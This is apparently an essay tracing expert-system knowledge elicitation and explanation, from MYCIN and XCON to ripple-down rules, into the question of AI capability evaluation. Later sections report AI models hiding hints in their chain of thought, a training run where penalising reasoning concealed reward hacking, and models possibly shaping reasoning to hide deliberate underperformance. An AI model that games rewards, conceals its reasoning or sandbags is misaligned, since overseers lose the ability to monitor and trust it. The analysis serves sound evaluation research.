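The rules the pathologists stated were much worse at putting the right disease first. They look almost as good on the second line only because the program could list nearly three diseases per case. This is what we would expect if the pathologists knew more than they could say, since their diagnoses contained information missing from their rules.

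Oddly, one of the two ways to reach a diagnosis of purple seed stain under the learned rules doesn't mention colour. It requires normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size. A rule like that can work well for a fixed set of diseases but fail when a new one is added.

Ben-David and Mandel (1995) raised a different objection in *Classification Accuracy*. The learning program already contained some expert knowledge, so the test compared examples plus expert knowledge with expert knowledge alone. The University of Illinois team had also chosen which plant features to record, and choosing good features is a large part of the work.

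Ben-David and Mandel ran a small test without that help. Business students graded 100 imaginary lecturers based on four qualities, then wrote rules describing how they had done it. Most students finished grading in under 20 minutes but took over an hour to write the rules. The researchers trained a small neural network on 70 percent of each student's grades and tested it on the rest. For all 14 students in the analysis, the network predicted the grades better than the student's own rules did, with an average squared error of 0.32 compared with 1.27. The students were not experts, and their rules were first drafts, whereas the MYCIN team revised its rules repeatedly. Another 25 students graded the lecturers but didn't produce usable rules. The test is still good evidence that people can make consistent judgements without being able to write down how they make them.

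There are also doubts about the soybean data. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) passed on notes by Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham who had examined the public copy. Edwards found 144 cases in which the stem was recorded as both normal and fallen over. Another 39 listed a colour for the stem canker though the plant had none. When Edwards worked through some of the pathologists' rules by hand, the results did not match the published ones. Michalski's group sent another file, but that was not the original data either.

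Edwards traced most of the stem errors to a yes/no code that someone had probably reversed. Correcting the contradictions only raised the average identification rate in Edwards's own analysis from 82.9 to 83.0 percent, so these errors probably do not explain the gap between the two sets of rules. The exact figures are hard to confirm because the original data are missing. A difference of 26 percentage points on 340 cases is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one crop and one research group.

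### Can a language model do the knowledge engineer's job?

A learning program can copy an expert's decisions without producing a readable account of them, but a language model can at least put what it infers into ordinary sentences. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on maths tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a child's mistake and condensed the answers into three steps. Cho and colleagues gave 320 tutoring conversations, with replies from both novices and experts, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and prompted it to list the steps in the experts' thinking.

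They then used each list as guidance for answering new mistakes. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, those based on the steps it had inferred from the conversations scored 0.25 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than those based on the steps from the interviews. When people with no experience of tutoring maths wrote the replies, the difference was 0.52 points. Newer models from Anthropic gave similar results in the first test, but an older, weaker one did worse with its own steps than with those from the interviews.

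The gains were mostly in how caring the replies were rated, and one of the inferred steps is to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. Neither test found a statistically significant gain in usefulness over the interview steps. General tips on correcting students, taken from a college web page, scored about as well overall as the inferred steps but lower on usefulness. GPT-4o also did the scoring. Its ratings agreed fairly well overall with those of eight experienced tutors (rank correlation 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54).

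The title therefore claims more than the evidence shows. Cho and colleagues tested whether the steps led to higher-rated replies, not whether they describe how the experts think. With the inferred steps, GPT-4o's replies outscored the experts' own, so the ratings must reward something besides resemblance to an expert. In another condition, GPT-4o wrote the steps without seeing any conversations, and its replies scored as well with those steps as with the ones from the interviews. Like the people in Burton's last study, the model had produced a convincing account of expertise without seeing what these experts did, although it had presumably read a good deal about teaching. Scores rose a further 0.28 points when it could read the tutors' conversations, which is better evidence that it learned something from the tutors.

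## Did failed elicitation cause the decline of expert systems?

Failed elicitation only partly explains why the expert-system industry shrank after the late 1980s, though it is a common explanation. Engineers struggled to get knowledge out of the experts, which made programs expensive to start and left gaps in them. But many of the programs that companies gave up had worked well until they ran into problems with upkeep and management.

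### What happened to the industry

Brian Gaines co-founded a series of workshops on knowledge acquisition in 1986, at the height of the boom. In *Knowledge Science and Technology* (2000), he recalled that more than 7,500 people had come to the main AI conference in Los Angeles in 1985, and compared the atmosphere to a rock concert. A market projection from that year showed the AI industry growing from $719 million in 1985 to $4.2 billion in 1990, and expert systems growing elevenfold, from $74 million to $810 million. Specialised AI computers made up the largest share of the total.

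*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) reports that the expected $4 billion market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. By 2000 Teknowledge, one of the first two companies to come out of Feigenbaum's laboratory, had about 50 employees and annual revenue of $12 million. Gaines checked a list of over 60 expert-system products and found that most of the companies behind them no longer existed.

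The programs themselves did better than this suggests. Gaines describes one at the drug company Eli Lilly that monitored fermentation tanks and paged a human when something looked wrong, which saved one expert 40 hours a month. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, although companies are more likely to publicise their successes.

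Some of the technology also survived under other names. Gaines calls this the Michie effect, after the AI pioneer Donald Michie, who noticed that people stop calling a technique "intelligent" once they understand how it works. Neuron Data, an expert-system company, became Blaze Software and supplied rule-writing tools for ordinary business databases. The web also let people get expertise without an expert system, by finding a human expert or reading what one had written.

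### "Too hard to get the knowledge"

In 2018 the Computer History Museum in California asked a group of expert-system pioneers why their industry had declined. The transcript, *AI* (2018), includes a direct statement of the usual explanation, which is that elicitation failed. Feigenbaum recalled asking the president of Fujitsu Laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to the United States, and the president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

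Reid Smith, who had worked on these systems at the oil-services company Schlumberger, suggested that the commercial tools did little to help with this. Feigenbaum agreed, and said of the companies, "We were selling reasoning, not answers." By the Knowledge Principle, a customer who bought an empty inference engine had bought the less important part, and still had to find and question experts.

This explanation fits what some of the companies did next. Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter about the industry, told the meeting that several had moved into "business rules", an organisation's procedures written as rules for a computer to enforce. The knowledge was usually already in a rulebook, so nobody had to draw it out of an expert. Gaines similarly found that expert systems had done well where people had laid down the rules in advance, as in government codes and operating manuals. If the same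 kind of engine sold better when the knowledge was already written down, the cost of elicitation was probably one of the obstacles.

Harmon blamed a lack of demand. He argued that few companies had ever needed an expert system, and that thirty years later they still weren't asking for them. Doug Lenat and Peter Friedland, who had both worked in the industry, disagreed. Lenat thought the tools were too complicated, and remembered customers switching off one product's advanced features because they didn't understand them. Friedland put more weight on poor chief executives. Brad Allen, from the company Inference, said that early government money had led expert-system companies to misjudge the size of the market.

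These are recollections from about three decades later, mostly by people who had founded or worked for the companies. They show how many explanations insiders found plausible, but they can't establish which mattered most.

### Was it the experts or the interviews?

Even where getting the knowledge was the main difficulty, the experts may not have been the cause. In *The knowledge acquisition bottleneck*, Cullen and Bryman (1988) partly blame engineers who relied on unstructured interviews. The yield studies support this view, since open conversation was one of the least productive techniques tested.

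Alex d'Agapeyeff, whose British company Expertech sold tools for building expert systems, went further and doubted that there was a general bottleneck. His paper *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* proposed that elicitation is easy, hard or virtually impossible "depending on the expert and the expertise". Expertech and its customers had built some 2,000 knowledge bases, and he was mystified by the idea that experts were inarticulate. He thought a confident expert with the right prompting would "exhaust any knowledge engineer".

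In one informal experiment, Expertech got 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four common conditions. By the end they could agree on draft rules for all four, though the drafts were far from complete.

The prompting was essential. D'Agapeyeff considered unprompted interviews a "dubious" way to get rules, and preferred to have a rough program running as early as possible so that the expert could correct its mistakes on the spot. The MYCIN team had used the same cycle, but with a slower turnaround. A new combination of circumstances could lead an expert to state a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of. Late in one project, for example, an engineer first learned that "blue widgets" existed when an expert mentioned them in passing.

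The method's success makes sense if experts, like the surgeons, can supply much of what they leave out once something reminds them of it.

D'Agapeyeff's experience does not show that elicitation was easy in general. The company chose narrow tasks and advised changing a project's scope when the know-how proved "too intangible" to program, so the hardest cases would tend to be missing from its record. D'Agapeyeff, who had tools to sell, admitted that the evidence of success was mainly anecdotal and that experts rarely volunteer the rules they use to check their own work. It was therefore easier to get many rules from an expert than to get all the important ones.

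Researchers and companies may have been working on different problems. An editorial in the same journal, *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, said that the bottleneck "slogan" had motivated many researchers, but that nobody really knew whether industry was using their results.

### XCON and the cost of keeping up

XCON shows how a program could run into trouble after engineers had obtained the knowledge. The computer maker DEC used it to turn a customer's requirements into a full specification for a computer system. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. A university lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and that it was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

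But DEC kept changing its products. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 3,100 rules a year, several times as many as MYCIN had in total. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it. Wright (1993) says the most serious drawback to emerge after XCON went into use in 1981 was the effort of maintaining its rules.

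These figures measure how much changed, not the cost of the changes, so they can't be compared with the $25 million. They do show that a company could get the knowledge, use it profitably and still struggle. Better interviews would not have prevented the changes that came from DEC releasing new computers.

Gill's survey suggests that such trouble was common. Gill traced, by telephone, an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were thriving. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain the losses. The most important reasons seemed to be that users didn't accept the system, that the company couldn't keep its developers or manage the change from development to maintenance, or that the company's priorities had shifted.

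Nurminen (2003) describes a smaller study in which Duchessi and O'Keefe compared three successful and three failed systems. They also found that success depended on factors such as management support, the urgency of the problem and whether users had a personal stake in the system.

Gill's result is good evidence that failed elicitation did not cause companies to abandon working systems, but it provides little evidence about systems that nobody finished. If a company gave up on a project because its experts could not explain what they knew, the project would probably never have appeared in a catalogue of commercial applications. Failed elicitation could also be why users didn't accept some systems. D'Agapeyeff noticed that users quickly spotted rules based on what an expert thought would look impressive instead of what the expert really did.

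### What the engineers did not see

Critics also complained that expert systems were brittle, meaning they worked well on the cases their builders had in mind and failed badly just outside them. People in the field called this falling off the "knowledge cliff". Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, pointed out that the programs often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. Such a program can apply its rules to an unsuitable case without warning.

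D'Agapeyeff gives an example of knowledge that a literal rule misses. The law allowed simpler formalities for estates worth less than £5,000, and a conventional program would follow that limit exactly. An expert at a bank might treat an estate of £5,200 the same way, because the bank already had safeguards for the smaller estates. Someone who asked the expert only for the rule would learn the £5,000 limit but not this flexibility in applying it.

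The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who did extended fieldwork among builders of expert systems, thought the builders' assumptions were partly responsible. They regarded knowledge as something to extract from an expert's head, and tended to overlook what people do without mentioning it and what they rely on colleagues for. *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) argues that the builders left out much of what they did when they described their own "work". They were just as selective when they studied experts, so their programs were built on an incomplete picture and failed in real situations. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy's student paper on Forsythe's research, adds that the builders relied on interviews, often with a single expert, and did not watch experts at work.

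Forsythe's fieldwork is strong evidence about how engineers worked but weaker evidence about what would have fixed the programs, because it did not compare systems built from interviews with systems built from watching people at work. Roy objects that Forsythe concentrated too narrowly on the engineers. Anyone using a formal language for knowledge must decide in advance what kinds of things exist and how to reason about them. On this view, an engineer who had watched an expert for months would still have had to leave out whatever the rules could not express.

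Gaines took the criticism further, drawing on William Clancey, a pioneer of expert systems who later criticized them. Clancey argued that knowledge is a capacity to act well in a situation, and that any set of written rules is only a partial model of it. If so, some of the missing rules were never in the expert's head. An expert facing something unfamiliar works out a response on the spot, which no earlier interview could have recorded. Gaines considered the failure to reproduce this kind of practice the greatest obstacle to expert systems, and concluded that the large-scale transfer of expertise that had excited industry in the 1980s had "failed to materialize".

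### From extracting knowledge to building a model

By the late 1980s many researchers had stopped thinking of elicitation as extraction. Ian Neale's review of the field's methods, *First generation expert systems* (1988), criticized builders for putting too much trust in textbooks and in experts' claims about how they solved problems. It described knowledge acquisition as creating a conceptual model of the expert's knowledge and reasoning. The engineer and the expert would build this model together, and it didn't have to match anything stored in the expert's mind.

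The best-known method of this kind was KADS, which researchers at the University of Amsterdam and their European partners developed during the 1980s. KADS separates knowledge into layers, including a domain layer for facts about the subject, an inference layer for the basic reasoning steps that use those facts, and a task layer for ordering the steps to reach a goal. Nobody built MYCIN this way, but its knowledge can illustrate the layers. The link between a Gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen and *Bacteroides* belongs in the domain layer. Matching a patient's test results to possible organisms belongs in the inference layer, and deciding to list the likely organisms before ruling any out belongs in the task layer.

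KADS also included a library of ready-made models for common kinds of task, such as diagnosis. An engineer could pick one before the interviews and use it to guide the questions. If the model included a step for telling two similar diseases apart and the expert hadn't mentioned it, the engineer could see the gap without waiting for a patient whose case exposed it. But an engineer may not think to ask about anything the model leaves out.

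Gaines and the computer scientist Paul Compton preferred to write rules with exceptions (the basis of a method called ripple-down rules), so that each failure led to a small correction. Both approaches start from the premise that an expert's first account will be incomplete.

### Which of these were failures to elicit?

Elicitation can fairly be blamed for a failure if better questioning of the same expert would have prevented it. Better questioning would not have removed the need to keep updating XCON, because the knowledge itself kept changing. It also would not have prevented the weak market or the loss of developers.

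Brittleness was partly a failure of elicitation. The bank's expert could have explained what to do with an estate of £5,200 if someone had asked, and experts whose checking rules never reached the program could have explained those rules too. But if Clancey is right, no one could have elicited in advance a response that the expert had yet to work out. We might learn most about how often elicitation failed from the projects that companies abandoned before they had a working program, but those projects are the least likely to have left a record.

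None of these writers compared knowledge elicitation with testing AI models, but the bank's unstated tolerance and the blue widgets closely parallel an ability that a test misses. In both cases, the knowledge existed and the questioner had no reason to ask for it. The fall in the industry's revenue doesn't measure how often that happened, since XCON would have been just as hard to maintain if its experts had told DEC everything they knew.

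## Can an expert's or a model's own explanation be trusted?

People and AI models both give explanations that sound right but don't describe what produced their answers. These false reasons can be harder to notice than the steps the surgeons left out. Somebody who tries to follow an account may discover that a step is missing, but a false reason makes the account look complete. People report most reliably when they say what they are attending to during a task, and less reliably when they explain afterwards why they did something. A model's written reasoning can also omit what decided the answer, and some kinds of training make this worse.

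### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known case against self-explanation is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

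Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. When someone asks for a reason, people pick a cause that seems plausible, much as an outsider would.

Another of their experiments tests this idea more directly. They had 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and removed a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies. Removing it made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect. This similarity means the readers were probably also guessing, rather than reporting what had affected them.

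On this view an explanation can still be correct, because the obvious cause is often the real one. But an expert who followed the textbook and one who merely assumes they did would give the same explanation, so a knowledge engineer can't tell them apart from the explanation alone.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although the two researchers were themselves poor at predicting which influences would matter. Their experiments show that nearly everyone in a group can be mistaken about a cause, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. The participants were also shoppers and students, not experts explaining a professional decision.

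### When to believe a verbal report

Three years later, Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the reliability of a report depends on how the researcher gets it. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud puts this information into words as it comes up. Someone who answers later may have forgotten it, and anyone asked about something they never attended to can only infer an answer.

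Ericsson and Simon argued that much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from unsuitable questions. Some gave people enough background to work out an answer without consulting their memories, and some came too long after the event. Others asked how people would have behaved under different conditions, so people had no memory to report.

The stocking result fits this reply only partly. Delay can't explain it, because the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people chose. But no single shopper could have observed the effect of position, which shows up only when somebody compares many people's choices.

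A card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite also supports the reply. People put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But stating a simple rule and then following it is much easier than explaining a diagnosis.

Pressing someone for an explanation can produce a false one. In another study they discuss, a boy learned to tell from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. The experimenters kept asking, and he eventually gave a description that contradicted the actual signals. A knowledge engineer who refused to accept "I don't know" could have turned that description into a rule.

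Ericsson and Simon give more weight to specific reports. A person who merely agrees that they broke a problem into smaller goals may be guessing, but a guess is less likely if they immediately name the goals and those goals fit the other evidence about how they solved the problem. Ericsson and Simon also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who said that a protocol is reliable only for "what it positively contains". By that standard, the geologist's remarks about quartz and mica in the Shap granite session are good evidence about the rock, but not about how the geologist recognised it.

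The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking, which is most of what Ericsson and Simon wanted to use. They disagreed mainly about whether people can also report the processes that connect these. Ericsson and Simon conceded that nobody had yet run studies designed to settle this for the kinds of judgement Nisbett and Wilson had examined. Later experiments found substantial forgetting or fabrication in retrospective reports, which is a good reason to check them against behaviour even when the questions were good.

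### The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules

When MYCIN asked a physician a question, the physician could type WHY, and the program would print the rule it was trying to apply. This was better than an expert's explanation in one respect, because it came from a record of the steps the program had actually taken. However, Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, found that the printed rules still explained very little.

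Clancey was building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and had expected to reuse the explanations without much trouble. One of the rules was:

> IF the patient is less than 8 years old,
> THEN don't prescribe tetracycline.

MYCIN's rule exists because the drug accumulates in growing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but the rule didn't include that reason. MYCIN could give the right advice without it. An expert can use the rule's purpose to judge when an unusual case justifies breaking it, but a student who knows only the rule can't.

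MYCIN's order of questions was also hard to explain. The program tried competing rules in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. The order of conditions within a rule, however, often reflected a plan. A rule writer might put "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial" because a doctor would establish them in that order. MYCIN had no record of the plan, so a student watching it could not tell a deliberate order from an arbitrary one.

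When Clancey's team asked the physicians for the missing reasons behind rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't give any, or answered so slowly and tentatively that Clancey doubted they were reporting steps they consciously took. The intermediate steps are the same for every young patient, so a doctor doesn't need to go through them each time.

A false explanation can even be useful. Teachers long told medical students to think of bacteria "eating" glucose, which helps them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but the sign still works. A knowledge engineer who tested the resulting rule on patients would find that it performed well, but the test wouldn't show whether the explanation behind it was true.

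In 1981 Clancey wanted to record the reasons for an expert system's rules alongside the rules. By 1993, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he had come to regard such reasons as "post-hoc design rationales". They help later readers understand why somebody wrote a rule and how to improve it, but they don't prove the rule correct.

### Explaining to whom, and compared with what?

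Paul Compton reached a stronger conclusion from maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a medical expert system at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. The system added comments to laboratory reports, including thyroid tests, to help general practitioners interpret them. In *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* (2013), he recalls that the knowledge base doubled in size in four years while accuracy rose from 96 to 99.7 percent. The number of rules had to double to handle fewer than four more cases in every hundred.

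Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, claim that experts "never report on how they reach a decision" and instead justify why the decision is correct. The justification varies with the context. For example, a doctor might cite one test result to explain why a patient isn't healthy, and another when a colleague suggests a rival diagnosis. Compton and Jansen think that each justification is accurate and adequate in the context where the expert gives it, and that problems arise when an engineer turns it into a general rule. D'Agapeyeff similarly suspected that written methods could be "mere post hoc rationalizations" of what people do.

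"Never" is too strong if it covers every kind of task, because the people sorting cards stated a rule and then acted on it thousands of times. Compton and Jansen's evidence comes from repairing one system, and it would look much the same if experts reported real steps but left out the exceptions. An engineer doesn't have to decide between these accounts. Either way, the rule will fail on some later patient, and someone will have to correct it without changing how it handles the cases it already gets right.

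### Ripple-down rules

Compton and his colleagues designed ripple-down rules to make that correction easy. The expert doesn't have to state general knowledge in advance. The program gives a conclusion for a real case, and if the conclusion is wrong, the expert supplies the right one and picks out something that distinguishes this case from an earlier one. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, illustrates the method with animals. Suppose the program has seen a frog and a leopard, and has two rules:

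> Rule 1: IF it croaks, THEN it is a frog.
> Rule 2: OTHERWISE, IF it has black spots, THEN it is a leopard.

Then a toad comes along. It croaks, so rule 1 applies and the program wrongly concludes that it is a frog. The correction goes like this:

1. The expert enters "toad" as the right answer.
2. The program retrieves the frog that led the expert to write rule 1. This is the rule's "cornerstone case".
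3. The program compares the two records. Both animals croak and reproduce in water, but only the toad's record lists short back legs and black spots.
4. The expert chooses one of the differences, say the short back legs.
5. The program attaches a new rule to rule 1 as an exception: "EXCEPT IF it has short back legs, THEN it is a toad."

The program still classifies the original frog as a frog, because its record doesn't list short back legs. The leopard's classification doesn't change either, since the program considers the exception only after rule 1 has applied. The method would not have let the expert use "reproduces in water" instead, because the new rule would then have misclassified the frog.

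The exception may well be wrong as zoology. If another croaking animal with short back legs isn't a toad, the expert adds an exception to the exception. The method relies on the kind of explanation Compton and Jansen think experts give well. The expert only has to answer "Why is this a toad and not that frog?", and the program keeps the answer in the context where the expert gave it.

The method worked at scale in a pathology laboratory, according to *Ripple Down Rules*, a page from Compton's university, UNSW. The laboratory's pathologists added more than 16,000 rules as a minor extension of their normal work. But someone has to notice that a conclusion is wrong before they can correct it. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues therefore had the program issue a warning whenever a case had a value that had not occurred before on the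 same path through the rules. In a first trial, they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program warned about every error but also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 percent of cases. In larger trials with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all.

They also noticed that experts' answers became speculative when questions went beyond cases the experts had experienced, which is another reason to wait for real cases instead of asking about imaginary ones. None of this proves the psychological claim. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, a paper on the theory that knowledge depends on the situation in which people use it, pointed out that an experiment was still needed to show how well tools such as ripple-down rules addressed the problem.

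### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

Many current AI models generate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before their final answer. This partly resembles thinking aloud, because the model uses the text it has already generated to produce the next words. But much of the network's computation doesn't appear in the text. Ericsson and Simon's reasons for trusting people who think aloud come from a theory of human memory, so they don't automatically apply to models. Researchers have to test whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reveals what led to the answer.

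In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The researchers knew the hint had mattered because they had compared answers with and without it, just as Nisbett and Wilson knew that position mattered in their stocking experiment from the pattern of choices. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not describe current ones.

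Google's 2026 results concern a different danger, which is that training can teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. Developers train models partly by scoring their work, and a model can learn to get a high score by a shortcut that doesn't do the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

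| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of hacks the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who had monitored only the wording would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the 26 percent rise in suspicious features means 26 percent more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones would have gone from about 11 to about 46, a fourfold increase. (This is a rough calculation, because a solution can have such features without being a hack.)

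In a comparable Google run where the scoring process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The episode involved one small training run that was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites it as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

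Even at the end of that run, the reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks. Duncker's remark about protocols seems to apply here too. If a model's reasoning mentions a shortcut, that is a good reason to look for one, but there may be one even without a mention.

A model's reasoning is even weaker evidence if the model can shape it on request. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this very well, better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist. A model with this much control over its reasoning might also be able to hide deliberate underperformance.

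### Can models predict their own success?

A model's forecast of its own performance is easier to check than its account of its reasoning. Researchers ask the model how likely it is to succeed at a task, have it attempt the task, and compare the forecast with the result. They can judge the forecasts on two separate measures, calibration and discrimination. The forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, the model succeeds on about 70 percent of the tasks it gives a 70 percent chance. They discriminate well if the model gives higher chances to the tasks it completes than to the ones it fails. A model that gives every task a 90 percent chance but completes only half of them does badly on both measures.

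Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate whether they could answer a question correctly. The models did this well on familiar kinds of question, but their estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. This is a problem for safety testing, because evaluators often care most about new tasks.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied models' forecasts of their own success more directly. Every model they tested was overconfident, and several leading models became more so as they worked through multi-step tasks. Most models were still better than chance at telling which tasks they would succeed at and which they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, though Claude models were an exception.

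So models' forecasts contain some information. Since the models were usually overconfident, a forecast of failure may deserve more attention than a forecast of success.

But that argument applies to ordinary tasks, and a dangerous-capability evaluation asks about tasks that developers train models to refuse. A model may output "I can't do that" because it lacks the ability, because it has learned to decline, or because it has no suitable tool in that conversation. It may also have learned from its training data what AI systems in general can do, and much of that text describes older and weaker models. This last possibility would be the machine version of Nisbett and Wilson's finding, an answer drawn from a general theory and not from the case in hand. (The comparison is an inference, since none of these studies tested it.)

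A made-up example shows how much the reason for a denial matters. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model can do a task. Suppose models without the ability deny having it 90 percent of the time, and models with the ability deny it 30 percent of the time. A denial then lowers the chance that the model can do the task from 50 percent to 25 percent (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9)). If training to refuse raises the denial rate among models with the ability to 80 percent, a denial lowers the chance only to 47 percent, so it is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

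An evaluator seldom knows these rates for a dangerous task, so a denial with no stated reason should only slightly lower an estimate of risk. A denial that names an obstacle is more useful because the evaluator can test whether the obstacle is real. If the stated obstacle is that the model can't access the file it has to analyse, the evaluator can provide the file and run the task again.

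## How do evaluators draw out what a model can do?

Evaluators can give a model a fairer chance at a task by supplying a missing file, rewording the request, allowing more reasoning, letting the model try again, adding tools, fine-tuning the model, or using a version that its developer has not trained to refuse. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured gains ranging from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the method and the kind of task. Fine-tuning probably draws out the most ability, but it may teach the model the ability that the evaluator was looking for.

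### Prompts and token budgets

Changing the prompt takes little effort. Few-shot prompting, for example, adds a few worked examples to show the model what a good answer looks like. This can reveal an ability that a vague request did not, but the gain from a better prompt may be small, as it was in Cho and colleagues' tutoring experiment.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such gains in a 2023 review, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase would. Later work, such as *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), cites the review, and the AI Security Institute's similar figure may come from it. The models it covered are now several generations old, so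 its numbers are mainly of historical interest.

Current models can also write out much longer reasoning before they answer. They process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators cap how many tokens a model may use on each attempt. For a long time, raising the cap made little difference on hacking tasks because models soon got stuck. That changed in late 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on work with the security company Irregular. Newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8 percent of the institute's tasks.

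UK AISI's later report *More compute, more capability* explains why the cap matters so much. The longer a hacking or programming task takes a skilled person, the more tokens a model needs. A model needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an estimated 80 percent chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours.

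More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "high" effort, not "max". METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests that a single score is enough when extra spending hardly changes it. Otherwise, the measure has to account for the spending.

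### Trying again

Repeated tries can reveal an ability that a model shows only rarely. If each try has probability *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model succeeds on 2 percent of attempts, an evaluator who runs the task once will probably record a failure. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98^50). UK AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt with a cap of 50 million tokens. At that price, each success would cost $500 on average ($10 ÷ 0.02), which many criminals could afford.

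The formula can give the wrong answer if *p* is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model solves 2 percent of a 100-task benchmark on single attempts. If it has a 2 percent chance on every task, it would solve about 64 of them given 50 tries at each. But if it always solves two tasks and can't do the other 98, it will still solve only two. Evaluators therefore need to estimate *p* separately for each task.

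Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked. This is easy when the task is to break into a computer, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. But a set of fifty laboratory procedures with only one correct is much less useful to a person who can't tell which one it is.

### Tools, scaffolds and refusals

Even simple tools can make a large difference to a model's score. In the Hacker News thread *System Card*, be7a copied results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, tools raised that model's score from 56.8 to 64.7 percent and the older Claude Opus 4.6's from 40.0 to 53.1 percent. The scores with tools measure the model and its tools together, which is the right thing to measure if a malicious user would have the same tools.

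A scaffold that helps one model may be unnecessary for the next. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with software that gave them extra help, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal scaffold that relied only on vision.

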